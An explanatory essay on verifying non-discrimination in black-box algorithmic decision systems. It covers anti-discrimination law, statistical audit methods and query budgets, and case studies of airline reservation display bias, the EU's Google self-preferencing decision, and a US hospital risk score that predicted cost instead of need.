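# Verifying Non-Discrimination in Black-Box Algorithmic Decision Systems

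## What a duty not to discriminate asks of a system that cannot be inspected

Banks, employers, welfare offices and online platforms use automated systems to rank, score and select people and firms. Anti-discrimination law covers these decisions just as it covers decisions made by people. A bank may not refuse someone a loan because of race, however it reaches that decision. Checking compliance is harder when a computer decides. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning outsiders can observe the answers but cannot see the code, the data or the weights (the numbers a model learns in training and then computes with). An audit is a structured test of such a system against a stated requirement, carried out by someone other than its developers. How much an audit can establish depends on the exact requirement, how many answers the auditor can collect, and what else the provider (the company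 or public body that builds or runs the system) lets the auditor see.

### From application to decision

A lender's credit model has the same parts as most algorithmic decision systems. The inputs are what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income, debts, postcode and years in the current job. The objective is what the developers train the model to predict, for instance whether a past borrower kept up the payments for two years. The trained model uses the inputs to compute a score for each new applicant, say an 83% chance of repaying. The lender sets a threshold, perhaps 75%, then approves applicants who score above it and refuses those who score below.

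A disparity between groups can enter at any of these points. A lender that raises the threshold changes who gets credit without changing the model. Somebody also chose the objective, which is easy to overlook because it looks like a fact about the world. A model that predicts repayment and a model that predicts profit would rank the same applicants differently. A person may also review the result after the threshold is applied. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four UK regulators, uses the term "decision architecture" for the whole process, including any person who reviews the computer's answer before it becomes final.

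How much of a decision system can be inspected depends on who is inspecting it. A rejected loan applicant sees only the decision on their own application. A researcher can submit many inputs and see the resulting decisions if the system has a public interface, but usually doesn't know who the real applicants are. A regulator may be able to inspect the system itself. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, one of the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, can demand data and code from a firm and compel people to attend interviews. Even so, the Forum expects a firm that deploys a system to know more about it than the regulator does, and the developers who sold it to the firm may know more than either.

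### The duties

Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, the comparison is with how another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow a comparison with a hypothetical person, so an auditor can invent an applicant and submit the application. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* has a similar definition for nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex.

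Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral and is applied to everyone alike puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", and the person applying the rule cannot justify it. To be justified under the EU directive, the rule must pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Under the British Act, it must be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Section 13 of the Act allows that defence for direct discrimination only where the protected characteristic is age.

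Neither text defines "particular disadvantage" numerically. The directive allows national rules under which statistics can prove indirect discrimination, but it does not say which statistic to use, for which population, or how large a difference is too large. An audit can return a yes or a no only after someone has specified these things, and most anti-discrimination statutes do not specify them.

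In the United States the two duties go by the names disparate treatment and disparate impact, and federal agencies have lately abandoned much of the second. Lenders used to face an "effects test" in Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, its page on the regulation. A client note from a law firm, Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, gives July 21, 2026 as the date on which the change took effect. The Federal Trade Commission has ended its own enforcement of such claims, as Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers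 sued over the Regulation B change in October. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes what the old rule banned: lending policies with discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. (Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.)

States can still impose the duty. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders are asking a federal court to strike down. The lenders argue that the rule pushes them toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This difficulty is real but probably less severe than they suggest, because a lender can also look for a different input that predicts repayment about as well and leaves a smaller gap between racial groups. The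 lender does need to know applicants' race to measure that gap.

Some duties of equal treatment protect firms. Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than those of rivals. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found Alphabet in breach because Google Search favoured Alphabet's own services, including comparison shopping, flights, trains and lodging. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, put the fine at €460 million and dated the start of the breach to March 2024. Such a case involves no protected characteristic. The auditor compares the platform's product with a rival's, and has to account for the possibility that the platform's product ranked first because it was the better answer. To do this, the auditor needs a measure of quality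 that the platform did not supply.

### Why deleting the characteristic is not enough

Suppose a lender serves a city with two districts, North and South. It deletes ethnicity from the inputs and keeps the postcode. Past borrowers in South missed more payments, so applicants from South get lower scores, and the lender approves 60% of applicants from North and 40% from South. Within each district it approves ethnic groups A and B at the same rate. But three quarters of group A live in North and three quarters of group B in South.

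Suppose the lender has 200 applicants from each group. It approves 110 from group A (90 of the 150 who live in North and 20 of the 50 who live in South) and 90 from group B (30 of the 50 in North and 60 of the 150 in South).

An auditor who changes only the ethnicity on an application will see no change in the decision, because the model has no field for ethnicity. Deleting that field therefore mostly satisfies the duty not to discriminate directly. But a lender who chose to use the postcode in order to keep group B out is still treating people worse because of their ethnicity, and an auditor can't detect that motive from the model's answers. The deletion does very little to prevent indirect discrimination, because the postcode is a proxy, an input that carries information about ethnicity. Removing the postcode too may not help much if the employer's name or the length of a tenancy carries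 the same information.

The lender is not necessarily guilty, but it would have to justify the 20 missing approvals. It may be able to do so by showing that the postcode improves its predictions and that no less harmful alternative would suffice. The deletion makes the missing approvals harder to count, because counting them requires knowing which applicants belong to group B. This is often a problem in American lending, since Regulation B limits the collection of certain protected information.

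### Measuring a difference between groups

The table keeps the same lender and adds one thing that nobody could know in practice: whether each applicant would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 | |
| Approved | 110 | 90 | |
| Would repay | 120 | 100 | |
| Would repay, but refused | 18 | 25 | |
| Would not repay | 80 | 100 | |
| Would not repay, but approved | 8 | 15 | |
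| **Selection rate** | 110/200 = 55% | 90/200 = 45% | 10 points |
| **False refusal rate** | 18/120 = 15% | 25/100 = 25% | 10 points |
| **False approval rate** | 8/80 = 10% | 15/100 = 15% | 5 points |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates, here 10 percentage points. (Dividing one rate by the other gives the impact ratio, here 0.82, which is the figure behind New York City's compulsory bias audits for hiring tools and the American four-fifths rule.) Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, turn the gap into a requirement that an auditor can test. If f(x) is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the lender complies when

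|E[f(x) | group A] − E[f(x) | group B]| ≤ η

where E is the average over the applicants in question and η is the largest gap that the regulator will tolerate.

Comparing error rates by group addresses a different complaint, that the lender wrongly refuses one group more often than another. In the table, among people who would have repaid, the lender turns away 15% of group A and 25% of group B. The lender could point to group A's higher repayment rate, 60% against 50%, to explain the whole gap in approvals, but that would not explain the gap in false refusals, which counts only people who would have repaid. A lender that evens out one of these measures may widen the gap in another, as Amsterdam's officials had to consider with their welfare fraud model.

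An outside auditor can rarely compute error rates, because they depend on knowing the true outcomes. In lending, nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a fictitious applicant created for a test has no repayment outcome. *Black-Box Testing and Auditing of Bias in ADM Systems* (2024), a survey of bias tests for automated decision-making, sorts the tests partly by whether they need this "ground truth". Selection rates require only the decisions, which partly explains why audits rely on them.

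### How many queries it takes

An auditor who sends 200 queries per group sees a sample, and another 200 would give slightly different rates. For two independent random samples of n queries each, with selection rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With both rates near 50%, the formula shrinks to 1.96 × √(0.5/n). For n = 200 that is 0.098, or about 10 percentage points. So if the auditor finds the 10-point gap in the table, the true gap could plausibly be between roughly 0 and 20 points. The false refusal rates are less precise, because only the 120 and 100 applicants who would repay count toward them. Their 10-point difference has a margin of error of almost 11 points, so the auditor could not rule out that there is no difference.

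Precise estimates take many queries because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of n, the number of queries per group. A margin of 1 percentage point requires 1.96 × √(0.5/n) = 0.01, so n ≈ 19,200, or about 38,400 queries across both groups. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) gives a few hundred queries as a typical budget for testing an image classifier. A lender would probably also notice tens of thousands of fake loan applications.

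Paired tests, in which the auditor submits the same case twice and changes only a signal of group membership, need far fewer cases because most of the variation between applicants cancels out. If the decision changes in only 8 of 200 pairs, the margin of error is under 3 percentage points. But pairs that differ only in ethnicity would show a gap of exactly zero for the lender with two districts, because they measure direct discrimination and that lender's problem is indirect discrimination.

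Besides sampling error, the audit can be wrong because its queries don't resemble the people who actually apply. The formula assumes that they do, and the auditor cannot confirm this from queries alone. If all the auditor's invented applicants live in North, where the lender approves 60% of each group, the measured gap stays at zero however many queries the auditor sends.

### Finding a violation and ruling one out

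For some duties, a single answer from the system is enough to prove a breach. Le Merrer and colleagues give the example of a flight-search site that claims to sort its results by price. If an auditor finds one expensive flight listed above a cheaper one, the claim is false, and the auditor can show the page as evidence. If the auditor finds no such pair, the claim could still be false for an input they haven't tried. They can conclude that it is always true only after trying every possible input, and most systems have far more possible inputs than an auditor can test.

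The auditor then has a statistical bound. Le Merrer and colleagues put the chance of hitting a violation at less than 1/N after N queries that find none. The usual 95% bound is looser, about 3/N. If violations affected 1.5% of inputs, 200 random queries would miss all of them about one time in twenty. A lender with a million applications a year could treat 3,500 of them unlawfully and still have an even chance of passing that 200-query test.

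One refused applicant from group B cannot prove a gap between group rates, so an auditor needs statistical evidence both to find indirect discrimination and to clear a system of it. The result therefore depends heavily on what the auditor presumes at the start. According to Cen and Alur, the auditor can either presume that the provider complies and look for evidence strong enough to reject that, or presume that it does not and leave the provider to supply evidence that it does.

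Suppose the regulator tolerates a gap of 5 points, and an audit with 200 queries per group finds a gap of 2. With a 10-point margin of error, the true gap could lie anywhere between −8 and +12, so the data cannot rule out either compliance or a breach. The lender therefore passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes a breach. At 19,200 queries per group, the range narrows to between 1 and 3 points, and the lender passes under either presumption. Cen and Alur warn that under a presumption of compliance, a clean result is never statistically significant proof of compliance, and the provider has every reason to hand over as little data as possible. Courts have their own steps for dividing the burden of proof, as Mobley v. Workday shows for the United States and the Deliveroo ruling in Bologna shows for Europe.

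### Kinds of access and ways to audit

An auditor with the weakest access to a working system can only query it from outside. Partial access to the internals adds information such as the probabilities behind an answer, and full access adds the weights and the ability to retrain the model. Access to training data and to documents, such as design notes, records of the provider's own tests and the definition of the objective, is separate. An auditor can have it without access to the model, or vice versa.

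*Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes six audit designs. They were intended for social media, but most also apply to other systems. In a code audit, the auditors read the program or a plain-English description of it. This is the best way to learn what the developers were optimising for, but a poor way to learn what happens to users. In large companies, even the engineers rarely understand the whole codebase. In a scraping audit, a program clicks and scrolls through a website and collects what it displays, though a small change of layout can break the program. An API audit gets similar data through an interface that the platform provides, so the platform decides what data to include unless a regulator can order more.

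Discrimination audits can use simulated or real users. In a sock-puppet audit, programs pose as users, and the auditor can give two of them identical histories apart from one trait, but they only imitate real users. In a crowd-sourced audit, volunteers record what the platform shows them, often with a browser extension. This captures real experience, but the auditor cannot isolate one trait, because two volunteers of different sexes also differ in age, job and browsing habits. A user survey is cheaper and can suggest where to look, but it depends on people's memory.

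Outside auditors also run legal risks. Le Merrer and colleagues warn that auditors may breach a site's terms of service, and that a judge may throw out results obtained by feeding real people's résumés into a job-matching system without their consent.

### Is query access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a system is not enough to audit it rigorously. Their basic point is that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about untested inputs. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and their guesses bias the result. A system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its internal reasoning stays biased, and a provider that knows the test cases can adjust the answers to those cases alone. The paper also argues that explanations built only from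 queries often misidentify which input drove a decision.

Access to the internals would allow a different sort of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect examples in which it did not. Showing that nothing inside the model distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones would give a much stronger reason to expect equal treatment in untested cases. Casper and colleagues concede that the tools for this are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem.

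Cen and Alur treat query access as the minimum that every auditor should get. They argue that the alternatives are less conclusive than they look. An auditor who has studied the training data and training procedure still doesn't know how the model in use behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce many different models. Queries test the model in use directly. They also don't expose trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse the same test when the provider changes the underlying technology. For laws about outcomes, which are measured as rates, Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor who knows the applicant pool needs more than query access.

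The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Cen and Alur also say that query access is often not sufficient. Their argument seems partly right for selection rates, because an auditor can count decisions more directly than by reading the model's weights. Casper and colleagues worry mostly about rare failures in very general models, where counting doesn't help. But Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the results of such audits are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if the provider lets the auditor query the same system it uses on everyone else, and Cen and Alur list manipulation among the problems still to solve.

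Trade secrets are a weaker objection to deeper access than providers tend to claim. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their analyses through a remote interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the provider's offices under confidentiality terms like those financial auditors accept. They also report that Google, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing.

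Both papers call for more than queries to establish why a system favours someone. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum cites the hotel-comparison site Trivago as an example. Anyone searching the site could have noticed that the top hotel was not the cheapest, but the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission had to inspect the algorithms to find that the ranking gave extra weight to hotels that paid Trivago a higher commission.

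## Airline reservation displays and the 1984 rule against biased ranking

In the early 1980s US regulators faced a ranking problem much like Trivago's. Travel agents looked up and booked flights on computer reservations systems owned by airlines. American Airlines owned the largest, SABRE, which listed competitors' flights alongside American's own. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that then regulated airlines, prohibited the systems' owners from ranking flights by airline and required them to tell anyone who asked how the ranking worked. The rules lasted twenty years, during which the owners found several ways to favour themselves without ranking by airline.

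### Seven lines on a screen

American and IBM began work on SABRE in 1951 to manage American's own reservations, according to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), a research paper that shares its title with the UK regulators' discussion paper. By the mid-1970s travel agents across the country could use it to book seats on most airlines. The airlines had discussed building a shared system for agents, but United and American pulled out and each built its own. *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990), which grew out of Continental Airlines' antitrust suit against the two, attributes much of their incentive to deregulation. New airlines started up and established ones entered new routes, so a single request could match a great many itineraries.

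A screen had room for about seven flights. The Department of Transportation, which inherited the rules from the Civil Aeronautics Board, reported in the Federal Register (1997) that agents were most likely to book the first flight listed. That flight was often the best one for the customer, but its position alone also brought it extra bookings. Travel agencies sold about 70% of all airline tickets, and each office relied mostly on one system. An airline that disliked its position on SABRE could not afford to leave, with a few exceptions, chiefly Southwest.

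American's employees called their work on the display "screen science". They learned that agents tended to choose the first flight even when it wasn't the best match for the request, and they picked display criteria that favored distinctive features of American's flights, such as its connecting airports. SABRE still had to be useful to agents, but the ranking was now also designed to increase American's revenue. According to Sandvig and colleagues, agents and competitors noticed that the top result was often an American flight much longer and more expensive than the alternatives.

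Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that preferential display, and the market share that came with it, was "the competitive raison d'etre" for creating SABRE. Sandvig and colleagues use the term "Crandall's complaint" for the question of why anyone would build and run an expensive algorithm if they can't bias it in their favour.

The argument has some force, since American had paid for the system and a supermarket may put its own brand at eye level. But a shopper can look at the other shelves, whereas most customers of travel agents heard only the flights the agent read out. SABRE was also probably worth owning without a biased display. In *Airline Competition* (1986), GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the finances and concluded that American and United were wrong to expect no incremental revenue from their systems once the Board's rules applied.

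### Three ways to move a flight up

To illustrate the problem the Board faced, suppose a simplified system scores each itinerary and lists the lowest score first. The score is the difference between the requested and actual departure times plus the elapsed time from departure to arrival, both in minutes.

A customer wants to leave at 9:00. The airline that owns the reservation system has a 250-minute flight at 9:20. Two smaller airlines together offer a 240-minute connection at 9:10, in which the passenger changes airlines partway. The connection scores better, but the owner can reverse the order by changing one thing.

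| Change | Owner's flight | Smaller airlines' connection | Listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 + 250 = 270 | 10 + 240 = 250 | Smaller airlines |
| Add 60 to every other airline's score | 270 | 310 | Owner |
| Add 30 whenever the passenger changes airline | 270 | 280 | Owner |
| List the owner's flight as 25 minutes shorter | 245 | 250 | Owner |

A paired test would catch only the 60-point penalty. If an auditor entered the same itinerary twice under different airline names, the two scores would differ by 60. The test would miss the penalty for changing airlines because it applies to every airline, and it would miss the false flight time because that is in the data before the system ranks anything.

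### What the Board prohibited and what it made public

The Board's rule became part 255 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. (Sandvig and colleagues misprint the title as 15.) The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), which includes later amendments, bars systems from using "any factors directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity" to order flights, and so rules out the 60-point penalty.

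Systems could otherwise rank flights by any service criteria, such as departure time or elapsed time, as long as the criteria did not reflect carrier identity and the system applied them consistently to all airlines and markets. Without the condition about markets, an airline that owned a system could have given elapsed time a heavy weight only on the routes where its own flights were fastest. Systems also had to show when a passenger would change aircraft.

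An owner could harm a competitor before ranking by leaving the competitor's flights out of the search. The Board therefore required each system to look for connecting flights through a minimum number of airports, called connect points.

The unusually broad disclosure clause in the Code of Federal Regulations required each system's operator to give anyone who asked the current criteria for selecting and ordering flights, the weight of each criterion, and "the specifications used by the system's programmers in constructing the algorithm". A competitor could then recompute the scores from published timetables and compare the resulting order with the one on the screen. One pair of flights in the wrong order would be evidence that the system was not following its stated formula.

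Letting "any person" request the ranking formula was sensible, because competing airlines had the expertise to check a ranking and a reason to do so. But this method works only if the formula is short enough for a person to read. A trained model can have millions of weights, and a competitor could not work out from them why one flight ranked above another.

The Board relied partly on a statute against deceptive practices in the sale of air travel, so it also avoided having to show how many bookings a biased display had diverted. That would have been difficult, because it meant separating customers who chose the first flight listed because it suited them from those who chose it because it was listed first. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1985 and accepted that the Board could prohibit practices that tend to deceive consumers without proving that they had deceived anyone.

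### Delta's complaint about elapsed time

In 1986 Delta Air Lines accused American of exploiting SABRE's use of elapsed time, a ranking criterion that named no airline. SABRE gave elapsed time a heavy weight, so flights with shorter listed times appeared higher on the screen. Delta told the Department of Transportation that American kept an internal timetable with the times it actually expected to achieve and used another, with shorter times, in SABRE. Delta called the second a "sham schedule", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Delta Claims Bias in American's Booking System*. The 25-minute change in the table is this alleged shortening. American denied keeping two schedules and said it had complied with the letter and the spirit of the rules.

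Delta put the possible loss to American's competitors at $120 million a year. To illustrate the stakes, Delta assumed that each of about 50,000 SABRE terminals diverted one $200 round trip a month, a rate it had not measured. A consulting firm's count of 44,300 terminals would lower the total to about $106 million. The Department could fine an airline $1,000 per violation, so it would have had to find 120,000 violations to match Delta's figure.

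If Delta was right, the disclosure clause would not have helped much. SABRE's published criteria could be neutral, and a competitor who recomputed the ranking from the same false times would get the same order. An investigator would have needed American's internal timetable or records of its flights' actual arrival times. Late arrivals alone would prove little because all airlines run late, so a fair test would compare American's usual delay with that of other airlines on the same routes.

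Publishing the weights might even encourage this sort of manipulation, because any airline could calculate how far up the screen a flight would move if it cut ten minutes from the scheduled duration. American, which owned SABRE, knew the weights whether or not they were published.

American later asked for other systems to give elapsed time less weight in ranking flights. The Department pointed out in 1991 that internal documents could explain the request, because they showed that elapsed time tended to give American's flights a poorer position. Most passengers prefer shorter trips, so there is a good case for using the criterion whichever airline it helps. But an airline can also argue for or against it out of self-interest, and an outsider who sees only the ranking cannot tell whether self-interest influenced the choice of criterion. The same difficulty arises with proxies in trained models,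 such as the hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of need.

### Closing the gaps, 1988 to 1997

In its *Study of Airline Computer Reservation Systems* (1988), the Department examined whether the ranking methods of the five airline-owned systems were still biased towards particular airlines. It also examined the size of the "halo effect", the extra passenger revenue that an airline earns because travel agents subscribe to its system. An agent who uses SABRE all day might book American more often even from a neutral list. Bias and the halo effect would both increase the owner's bookings. A high share of SABRE bookings for American therefore could not prove that the airline was still manipulating the display, and an auditor would have to examine the ranking itself.

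The Board had regulated only each system's principal display, and some owners responded by creating biased secondary displays. The Department got these owners to agree to stop, then prohibited such displays in 1992. It also stopped system owners from arbitrarily limiting how many connect points other airlines could designate.

Neutral-looking criteria were harder to address. The Department acknowledged in the 1997 Federal Register notice that an owner could choose criteria to match the way its own airline operated. Such criteria would help airlines that operated similarly and hurt those that didn't, but would not necessarily harm passengers, so the Department did not prohibit them in general. It acted on complaints from Frontier, Alaska and Midwest Express. Alaska and Midwest Express objected to a change in how Apollo, the second-largest system, displayed single-plane flights, on which passengers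 stay aboard through an intermediate stop. The change allegedly benefited United and US Airways, the principal owners of the company that ran Apollo.

The Department adopted two rules in 1997, which took effect in February 1998. The first required each system to offer at least one display that did not favour connections on a single airline over connections between airlines. In the example above, this means a display without the 30-point penalty. The display had to be at least as useful to agents as any other the system offered, so an owner could not comply by making a neutral list awkward to reach. The second rule required every display that combined several airlines' flights either to use elapsed time as a significant factor in selecting flights or to rank single-plane flights ahead of connections.

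The Department had also proposed that every display use criteria rationally related to consumer preferences, but it put this off for further study. The proposal was closer to what passengers need from a ranking, but compliance would have been much harder to check, because a system's owner can usually find some customers who prefer whatever its airline offers. The elapsed-time rule it adopted is easier to check, although the rule doesn't set a number for "significant".

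### The end of the rules

By 2004 the US airlines had sold their stakes in all four reservation systems operating in the country. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) describes airline ownership as the main reason for the rules. Airlines were also selling more tickets on their own websites, and could withhold discounted web fares from the systems to bargain for lower fees. The Department let most of the rules expire in January 2004. It kept the ban on display bias until 31 July because it thought systems might well bias their displays if the ban ended immediately.

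Once airlines had sold the reservation systems, the operators no longer had an airline owner to favour, but they could still sell better display positions to any airline willing to pay, much as Trivago favoured hotels that paid more commission. The Department recognised this risk, which it called the "sale of bias", and said it would rely on its general powers against unfair and deceptive practices.

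In 2016, the US Department of Transportation banned undisclosed bias by airlines and ticket agents in electronic displays of several airlines' flights, in a rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III*. A site may now favour an airline if it says so. Under the eCFR's *Minimum disclosure requirements for biased displays*, a notice at the top of each page of results must state that the flights are not in neutral order and that certain airlines receive preferential treatment. Every customer gets this notice, whereas under the 1984 rule people had to ask how flights were ranked. But the notice gives them much less information, and they still don't know how far down the page the best flight is.

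### Article 6(5) and Google Search

The European Union returned to prohibition with Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act, the basis for the European Commission's July 2026 decision against Alphabet. The platforms it covers must not favour their own services and must rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. The article sets no numerical target of the kind Facebook accepted for its ad delivery in 2022.

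The Commission applied a three-part test, which Rijo sets out. The test is met when Alphabet offers a service distinct from Google Search that appears in or beside the search results, other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and Alphabet treats its own service better. Flight search counts as distinct because users can filter and compare competing offers on the results page in order to buy one. The Commission found nine such services, including a solitaire game that Alphabet codes itself.

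Much of the evidence was visible to anyone using Google. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), a press release covering this fine and a separate one about Google Play, describes Google's services as appearing at the top of the page or with enhanced visuals and filters that competitors did not get. An auditor can record such differences without knowing any ranking weights. The case still took a long time. The duty applied from 7 March 2024, and the Commission opened proceedings that month and sent Alphabet four requests for information. According to the Commission's decision, Alphabet reported a year later that its existing measures complied and that it had not changed them.

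The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties of up to 5% of worldwide turnover. The deadline was 21 September, according to PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026). Rail, airline and hospitality groups welcomed the decision in a *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) but said the practical details of compliance remained unresolved.

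Google changed its European results on 8 September. *Google Search is being forced to change* (Mehta, 2026) reported that competing services such as Expedia and Booking.com can now appear before Google's own. *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google reworked the boxes that show comparison sites and added others for direct suppliers on hotel, flight, transport and product searches. In July, the Commission had described the changes Google was testing for free shopping, hotel and flight services as substantial progress, while it was still assessing the changes to shopping ads and sports results.

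*Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's statement to Reuters that the redesign caused the largest reduction in quality in the history of its search engine. This could be partly right, since some users presumably liked having Google's flight search at the top. But Google has an obvious interest in saying so, and its claim is harder to check than a claim about airline displays was. Regulators in the 1980s could use elapsed time as a rough measure of whether the first flight listed was a good one. There is no equally simple way to tell whether Google's hotel search is better than Booking.com's. In July the Commission and Google were still discussing how the decision should apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's AI-written answers, where there may be no ranked list to compare.

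## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of need

American Airlines had an obvious motive to choose ranking criteria that suited its own flights, but a provider can also disadvantage a group without such a motive, by training a model to predict the wrong thing. The best-known example is a risk score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The model predicted the cost of each patient's care, and less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients.

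### What the hospital's records showed

Many US hospitals run care management programmes that give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a large academic hospital that used a leading commercial tool. Their sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

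The researchers had the scores, the inputs and the definition of the target, and they could link each score to the patient's health records. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

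To estimate how many places this gap affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two candidates for a swap were equally healthy. The Black share of the patients put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure probably overstates what a workable rule would achieve, because the swaps brought in sick Black patients from below the threshold but never sick White ones. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness, the Black share of its highest-risk group was 26.7%.

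### A threshold of $5,000

Suppose a year's care costs $1,000 per chronic condition in group A and $700 in group B, because patients in group B find it harder to get to appointments. A hospital's model predicts everyone's costs perfectly, and the hospital admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $5,000.

Patients in group A need five conditions to get in, but patients in group B need eight, because seven conditions cost only $4,900 in their group. The hospital therefore turns away people in group B with five, six or seven conditions while admitting equally sick people in group A. At a score of $7,000, patients in group A have seven conditions and those in group B have ten.

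Moving the threshold doesn't fix this. At $3,500, patients in group B qualify with five conditions, but patients in group A now qualify with four. A more accurate model wouldn't help either, since this one already predicts cost without error.

Actual spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to use care even with insurance, because of transport, work and childcare, and that race also affects how patients and doctors deal with each other. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the researchers assigned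 them a Black doctor.

### Why the score passed the usual checks

The developers had left race out of the inputs. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs.

It also predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Such a score is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. But calibration only compares the score with the outcome that someone chose to record. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a calibrated model can still preserve a bias already present in that outcome.

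An auditor who compared only selection rates would have wrongly concluded that the score favoured Black patients. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients were above it, an impact ratio of about 0.63 for White patients. The score did select Black patients more often, but far less often than their health warranted.

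Queries from outside would not have revealed this. A paired test on race would have found no difference, as with the lender that deleted ethnicity. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, describe a similar test of treatment recommendations, in which the researcher changes the patient's name to one more common in another ethnic group. They warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to vary as a name.

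An auditor could have lowered the past costs while keeping the diagnoses fixed. If the score fell, that would have been a good hint that the target was cost. But the auditor still wouldn't have known that Black patients had lower costs at the same level of illness, because that is a fact about the patients, not the model. The researchers found it by comparing scores with health records, which didn't require the model's weights. For this kind of problem, an auditor should probably ask for the definition of the target and a good independent measure of outcomes before asking for the weights.

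### Changing only the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then used the hospital's data, again without race, to train three new models in the same way, each with a different target. They tested the models on the third of the data they had held back from training, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
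|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The paper describes the models' predictive performance as similar, which slightly overstates the similarity. Patients selected for chronic conditions accounted for about a quarter less of the total cost than those selected for cost, but about 40% more of the chronic conditions. The second difference matters more if the programme is meant to care for sick people.

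The tool's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tested a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes a better version of the product only as a goal for a later round of development.

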